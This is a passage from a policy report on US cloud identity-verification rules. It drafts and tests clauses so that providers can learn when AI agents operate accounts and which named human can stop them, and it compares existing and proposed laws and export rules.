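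Nobody has a good count of abusive accounts either. NSTAC found that the scale of abuse on US servers "is not well understood or documented", and it heard of no rigorous study of ways to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones. One government official told the committee there were no data on whether identity checks would be useful. This lack of evidence weakens the case both for and against the rule. NSTAC's conclusion that the checks would probably fail rests on the beliefs of its briefers, many of whom worked for companies that would have to pay for the checks.

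Their reasoning is still persuasive when applied to the most capable attackers. Hackers working for a government can pose as Americans by using US addresses, phone numbers and internet connections, or can take over a server someone else has rented. NSTAC's briefers also expected the rule to enlarge the market in stolen identities, because more criminals would need one to open an account.

Foreign hackers who moved to servers abroad would lose the disguise of an American address, so their move is less clearly a failure of the rule. NSTAC noted that such a move would create difficulties for agencies that depend on US legal process and opportunities for those that collect intelligence abroad. Driving hackers off US servers would partly achieve the 2021 order's original purpose.

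A move to foreign servers would be much less of a success for anyone who wants to recognize agents. An agent on a foreign server can reach the same websites and run the same programs, and it is no easier to identify. The US government would lose the customer file, the provider's voluntary help and any chance of adding an agent credential to the account.

### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have spent heavily for decades to follow identity rules that can be evaded. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. Identity checks are only part of that figure, which also covers monitoring transactions and reporting suspicious ones. The US government's own costs are much smaller. The White House's 2024 budget gave the Treasury's FinCEN $229 million.

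The history of bank reporting rules shows how much compliance depends on enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry. Evasion also rose. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began to split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. Congress later made structuring a crime.

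An avoidable rule can therefore change what companies do, at least once they expect to be penalized for ignoring it. It can also make evasion riskier. A bank customer who splits up deposits to evade reporting leaves a suspicious pattern and commits an offense, even if the money was legally obtained. A cloud rule could similarly make it riskier to lie about who owns an account. The false statement would give the provider a reason to close the account, and might give a prosecutor a charge that is easier to prove than hacking.

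The number of reports does not show whether money laundering has fallen, though. Some financial industry representatives told NSTAC that they considered their own KYC of limited use, and the committee could not obtain any study comparing banks with cloud providers. It also heard that people expect to open a cloud account much faster than a bank account, so the same delay would harm a cloud provider more. Agents increase that difference because they can finish a job in the time a bank takes to review a form.

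Banks' experience is therefore fair evidence that a cloud rule could get providers to keep better customer records, but only weak evidence that those records would reduce crime. Whether that is enough depends on which customers the rule targets. The objection that the rule is easily avoided is nearly decisive for government hackers. Ordinary criminals would have to buy an identity or find a host that did not ask for one, which would inconvenience them but not stop them.

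Most companies that use agents are not trying to hide. The Lisbon founders would give their names if the provider asked, and the owner of the DN42 agent probably would too. For customers like these, avoidance hardly matters, but the cost of an identity check does, because the provider can often find them through their payment cards already. A check would add most for accounts that are free or paid for with cryptocurrency, where no bank has checked the customer. These accounts also earn a provider the least, and an agent can most easily open them somewhere else.

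## How the rule could be rewritten, tested on four accounts

Most companies that use agents would probably say so if a provider asked, but the 2024 proposal would not require providers to ask. Commerce could add the question without starting over, and four other changes would address further gaps in the text. The model wording below was written for this report and does not come from any agency or bill.

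- Agent field: "The customer shall state whether an AI agent decides, or will decide, from day to day what the account does."
- Named human: "If an AI agent operates the account, the customer shall name an individual who can end the agent's access, and the provider shall confirm every six months, through a channel the agent does not control, that this individual still can."
- Handover notice: "The customer shall notify the provider within 30 days after an AI agent gains the power to issue access keys, change permissions or change the account's contact details."
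- US coverage: "This subpart applies to every customer, whether or not the customer and its beneficial owners are US persons."
- Reliance clause: "A provider may rely on an orchestrator's identity check if the orchestrator has verified the organization for which the agent acts, is subject to federal supervision, and agrees by contract to supply its records on request."

The agent field depends on who makes the daily decisions, because a question about automation would cover almost every large account. A backup script that calls an AI model once a night to summarize its logs would not count. If an agent proposes each change and an engineer approves it, the engineer is still deciding, and the customer could honestly answer no. For the Lisbon company, the true answer would have changed in June, when the agent took over the budget.

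The clause on the named human covers access to the account rather than control of the agent, because a provider can verify only access. The provider can ask the person to sign in and show that their login can cancel the agent's keys, but it cannot easily tell whether that person could shut down an agent running on another company's servers. Six months is a compromise, because people would soon click through a monthly request without reading it.

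Because staff may hand over an account gradually, the handover notice depends on particular permissions, which the provider's own systems record. The provider could also prompt the customer whenever a program's key gained one of these permissions. The Lisbon company's notice would have been due after September, too late to show that the agent was already doing the purchasing in March.

Covering US customers would be the most expensive change, since providers would have to check all of them. A narrower version could apply only the three clauses about agents to US customers, without requiring identity documents.

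The reliance clause is modeled on the bank rule. It requires the orchestrator to verify the organization because an employee might sign in with a personal account. A payments company might meet all three conditions, but a coding platform that knows its users only by email address could not.

### Results for the four accounts

Each of the test accounts raises a different problem:

- The Lisbon company's agent opens an account through an orchestrator, and the company's engineer directs the agent.
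- An Ohio company with two American owners lets agents run its price-comparison site. The owners have moved on to another business and no longer read the agents' reports.
- A design studio in Toronto runs its own account by hand. A stranger's agent finds one of the studio's access keys online and starts using it.
- An agent pays in Bitcoin for a server abroad. The host owns its machines, has no business in the United States and does not ask for a name.

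The table shows how well the proposal would recognize each account as drafted, and which changes would help.

| Account | Who is responsible | Whether software operates it | Whether humans direct the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon company | Yes as drafted; the reliance clause makes the check quicker | Not as drafted; yes with any of the three clauses about agents | Not as drafted; partly with the named human |
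| Ohio company | Not as drafted; yes with US coverage | Not as drafted; yes with US coverage and a clause about agents | Not as drafted; partly with US coverage and the named human |
| Toronto studio | Names the studio, not whoever sent the agent | No, with any change | No, with any change |
| Server abroad | No, with any change | No, with any change | No, with any change |

A "yes" assumes that customers answer truthfully. None of the changes would catch the Lisbon company if it lied about its agent.

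### The Lisbon company

As drafted, the proposal would identify the company but would not record that an agent runs its account. The agent field would fix that, and the orchestrator could perhaps fill it in automatically, since it can apparently distinguish many agents' requests from people's. The engineer would be the named human. Extending the rule to US customers would make no difference, because the company is foreign and already covered.

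The reliance clause would mainly save time, because the founders would not have to upload their passports again for every service the agent chose. But if the orchestrator misidentified a company, every provider that relied on its check would have the same wrong name. Separate checks might have caught the error.

Even with all five changes, the provider would have only occasional evidence that somebody directs the agent. Suppose the engineer confirms on December 1 and leaves the company on December 15. If nobody takes over, the agent has no human direction, but the next confirmation is not due until June. An engineer who stayed could also sign in and confirm twice a year without ever reading a report, so the check shows that somebody can stop the agent but not that they would notice a reason to.

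### The Ohio company

As drafted, the proposal exempts this account because the company and both its owners are US persons. The provider probably knows who pays the bill, but no rule would require it to verify that person's identity. The three clauses about agents and the reliance clause would not apply to this account either, because without US coverage they reach only foreign customers.

Extending the rule to US customers would, by itself, give the provider only the two owners' names. The rule would also need one of the clauses about agents for the provider to learn about them, and the agents themselves might answer the provider's questions if they handle the company's email.

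The most useful combination is US coverage and the named human. When the provider calls, either an owner answers and has to find out what the agents have been doing, or nobody answers. A passport check would not have produced either result. The call might also restore some human direction, at least briefly.

A redraft would have to specify what happens when nobody answers. Closing the account immediately could take down a working business. A milder response would keep the site online but stop the agents from starting new servers or issuing new keys until a human responds. This would extend an idea already in Commerce's proposal, that of restricting permissions while a provider verifies a customer. The duty would also have to cover accounts opened before the rule took effect, or it would miss companies whose owners lost interest years ago.

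### The Toronto studio

Here the file would be accurate but would name the wrong party. The agent field could make things slightly worse, because the studio truthfully stated that no agent operates its account, and an investigator who trusted the file might look for a human intruder. The studio has no agent of its own, so there would be no named human, and it could not send a handover notice about an agent it had never heard of. If the intruder used the stolen key to create a more powerful key, a prompt from the provider might alert the studio, but only if a person read it. US coverage would add nothing because the Canadian studio is already inside the rule, and no orchestrator is involved.

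The studio cannot declare a stranger's use of its account, so detecting that use is left to monitoring. The studio's "no" might still help a provider that watches for abuse. Activity typical of an agent would be unremarkable if the customer had declared one, but after a "no" it would contradict the customer's answer and might justify a short email. Most such discrepancies would probably be innocent, because honest customers would forget to update their answers.

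### The server abroad

All five changes fail here because Commerce has no provider to impose them on. Trump's order defines a US provider as a US person that offers IaaS, and a US product as one that a US person owns or that operates on US territory. The foreign host and its machines meet neither definition.

The special measures would not cover the sale either. Commerce could use them to stop US providers from renting servers to the host. That would hurt a reseller of American capacity, but this host rents out its own machines. The host's own government could require identity checks, and if enough governments did, an agent would have fewer hosts to rent from.

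### What Commerce could do under the 2021 order

Commerce could probably make most of the changes for foreign customers without a new law. Trump's order requires the department to set identification standards "at a minimum" and introduces the list of records with "including", so Commerce can add to the list. The standards may cover the "maintenance of an existing Account" as well as its opening, which supports the handover notice and the six-monthly confirmation. Commerce must also take account of "methods of opening an Account", and sign-up by an agent is arguably one of these. The reliance clause concerns verification procedures, which the order expressly requires Commerce to set.

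The agent field has the weakest connection to the order's purpose, because knowing that software operates an account does not identify the customer. Commerce could answer that the order is also meant to assist investigations, and that investigators read an access log differently when they know an agent produced it. That argument is reasonable, but a court might not find it sufficient.

Commerce could also use the order to reward disclosure. The order lets it exempt a "specific type of Account or lessee", as well as providers, so it could propose lighter checks for customers whose agents carry credentials from an issuer it trusts. It would probably have to show that these customers follow good security practice, since that is the ground for exemption mentioned in the order.

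The department would have to consult the public first, because the order requires it to propose these regulations "for notice and comment". It might try to add the agent field to a final version of the 2024 text. Courts usually allow such additions if they are a logical outgrowth of what the agency proposed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security did ask whether the list of customer details should be longer. A fresh proposal would be safer, because almost three years have passed and commenters in 2024 had little reason to expect the named human and the handover notice, which are bigger changes.

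### Why US customers would probably need a statute

In the US, by contrast, Trump's order requires providers to verify "a foreign person that obtains an Account", and its stated authority is to impose record-keeping "with respect to foreign transactions". Commerce therefore could not use it to regulate an Ohio company owned wholly by Americans.

A new presidential order would face a similar limit if it relied on the same statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, because those powers require a foreign interest. The president could plausibly require providers to question every customer enough to identify the foreign ones, although the Internet Infrastructure Coalition disputes even this. Requiring a call to the Ohio owners every six months would not serve that purpose.

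Some cases may be doubtful, such as one in which the Ohio company's agent ran on a foreign developer's servers. The developer would have a contract and perhaps some practical control, but its interest would be in the agent, and stretching the emergency powers that far would invite a lawsuit. Congress could avoid the problem by legislating under its ordinary power over interstate commerce. A statute could also cover customers of any nationality, so providers would not have to sort them.

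California's legislature passed a law of this kind in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, contained a customer-identity clause that did not distinguish between American and foreign customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the whole bill that September. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of a computing cluster would have had to:

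1. obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number;
2. assess whether the customer meant to train such a model;
3. repeat the assessment, and validate the details, before each further use on that scale;
4. keep the internet addresses used for access, with dates and times;
5. keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
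6. be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The payment details follow the 2021 order almost word for word. The requirement to be able to shut resources down goes further than the 2024 proposal and would let a provider act if a named human never answered the phone.

But the clause would not have covered the Ohio company's site. It applied to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 advanced AI chips at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each. It also did not mention agents as customers or operators. Another part of the bill dealt with AI models that act with limited human oversight, but as a possible cause of disasters. The clause let cluster operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of a particular individual's. That protects privacy, but it can leave the cluster operator without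 the name of a human who can stop an agent.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, the cloud bill that has advanced furthest in Congress, would not close the domestic gap. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. It would add "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so that the Commerce Department could control the use of American technology over a network as well as its shipment.

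The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as access "by a foreign person" to an item under US jurisdiction from a different location, if Commerce determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. During the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said the definition was limited to people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the printed text lists no countries. It also does not require identity checks, although Commerce could make them a condition of a license.

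The bill does not mention AI agents, but it covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". If a foreign company left an agent unsupervised and the agent rented restricted chips, Commerce could argue that the company was negligent even if no human knew about the rental. The bill keeps the stricter state-of-mind requirements for criminal liability.

In theory, the act might reach the foreign host that rented out a server for Bitcoin, if the server contained American chips and the customer was a foreign person. Commerce would first have to decide that renting out such a server posed a serious risk, which is hard to imagine for a machine that costs $5 a month. It would also have to determine the customer's nationality from a Bitcoin wallet.

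There is no sign that the act had become law by December 5, 2026. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, a July 30, 2026 analysis by the law firm Freshfields, reported that a companion bill was awaiting a Senate vote and gave the act a meaningful chance. It suggested that Congress might attach the act to the annual defense bill, which lawmakers almost always pass. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). It is unclear whether the final defense bill will include the act.

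Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a smaller measure, the Cloud Security Act, on June 26. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a news agency report. Such reports could help with a stolen account, but only after a provider had become suspicious.

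### Customer checks in the chip-export rules

Commerce has already imposed some customer checks through export controls. On January 15, 2026, it eased licensing for sales of certain advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to buyers in China and Macau. Under the new rule, Commerce reviews license applications case by case if the exporter meets several conditions, instead of presuming it will refuse them (Federal Register, 2026).

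Some conditions concern remote users of the chips. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and submit it to Commerce. It must also list the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or whose parent company has its headquarters in one of them. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must verify that the buyer will prevent military and other prohibited users from accessing the chips.

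The January rule requires checks on remote users only indirectly, as a condition of a more favorable license review, and it creates no general duty for cloud providers. The preamble calls for "rigorous" KYC procedures, but the rule does not mention AI agents or specify what a buyer must ask its customers. If a Chinese company's agent rented the chips, the company would presumably appear on the list under its own name, with nothing to show that software was using them.

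The rule on overseas data centers that took effect on November 19 goes further, requiring "robust due diligence" on customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). As in the 2024 proposal, this means control of the company, not of its account.

A redraft of the cloud proposal could usefully borrow from the November rule, which Morrison Foerster says can apply when a data center changes how it uses its chips after the original export, for example by starting to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Commerce has therefore already attached a duty to a change long after the sale, and a handover notice would attach one to a change in who operates an account.

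Export controls are also quicker to change. Johnson notes that Commerce used the 2018 act to issue the November rule without first consulting the public, whereas the 2021 order requires consultation. But the November rule is narrow. It starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units each, so reaching that threshold would take more than 570 of them.

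The bureau that drafted the cloud proposal may not be the one that decides whether to revive it. In announcing the November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The public can comment on that rule until January 19, 2027. Anyone who wants the government to consider agents as users of rented computers could say so in a comment, although this would not oblige Commerce to reopen the 2024 proposal.
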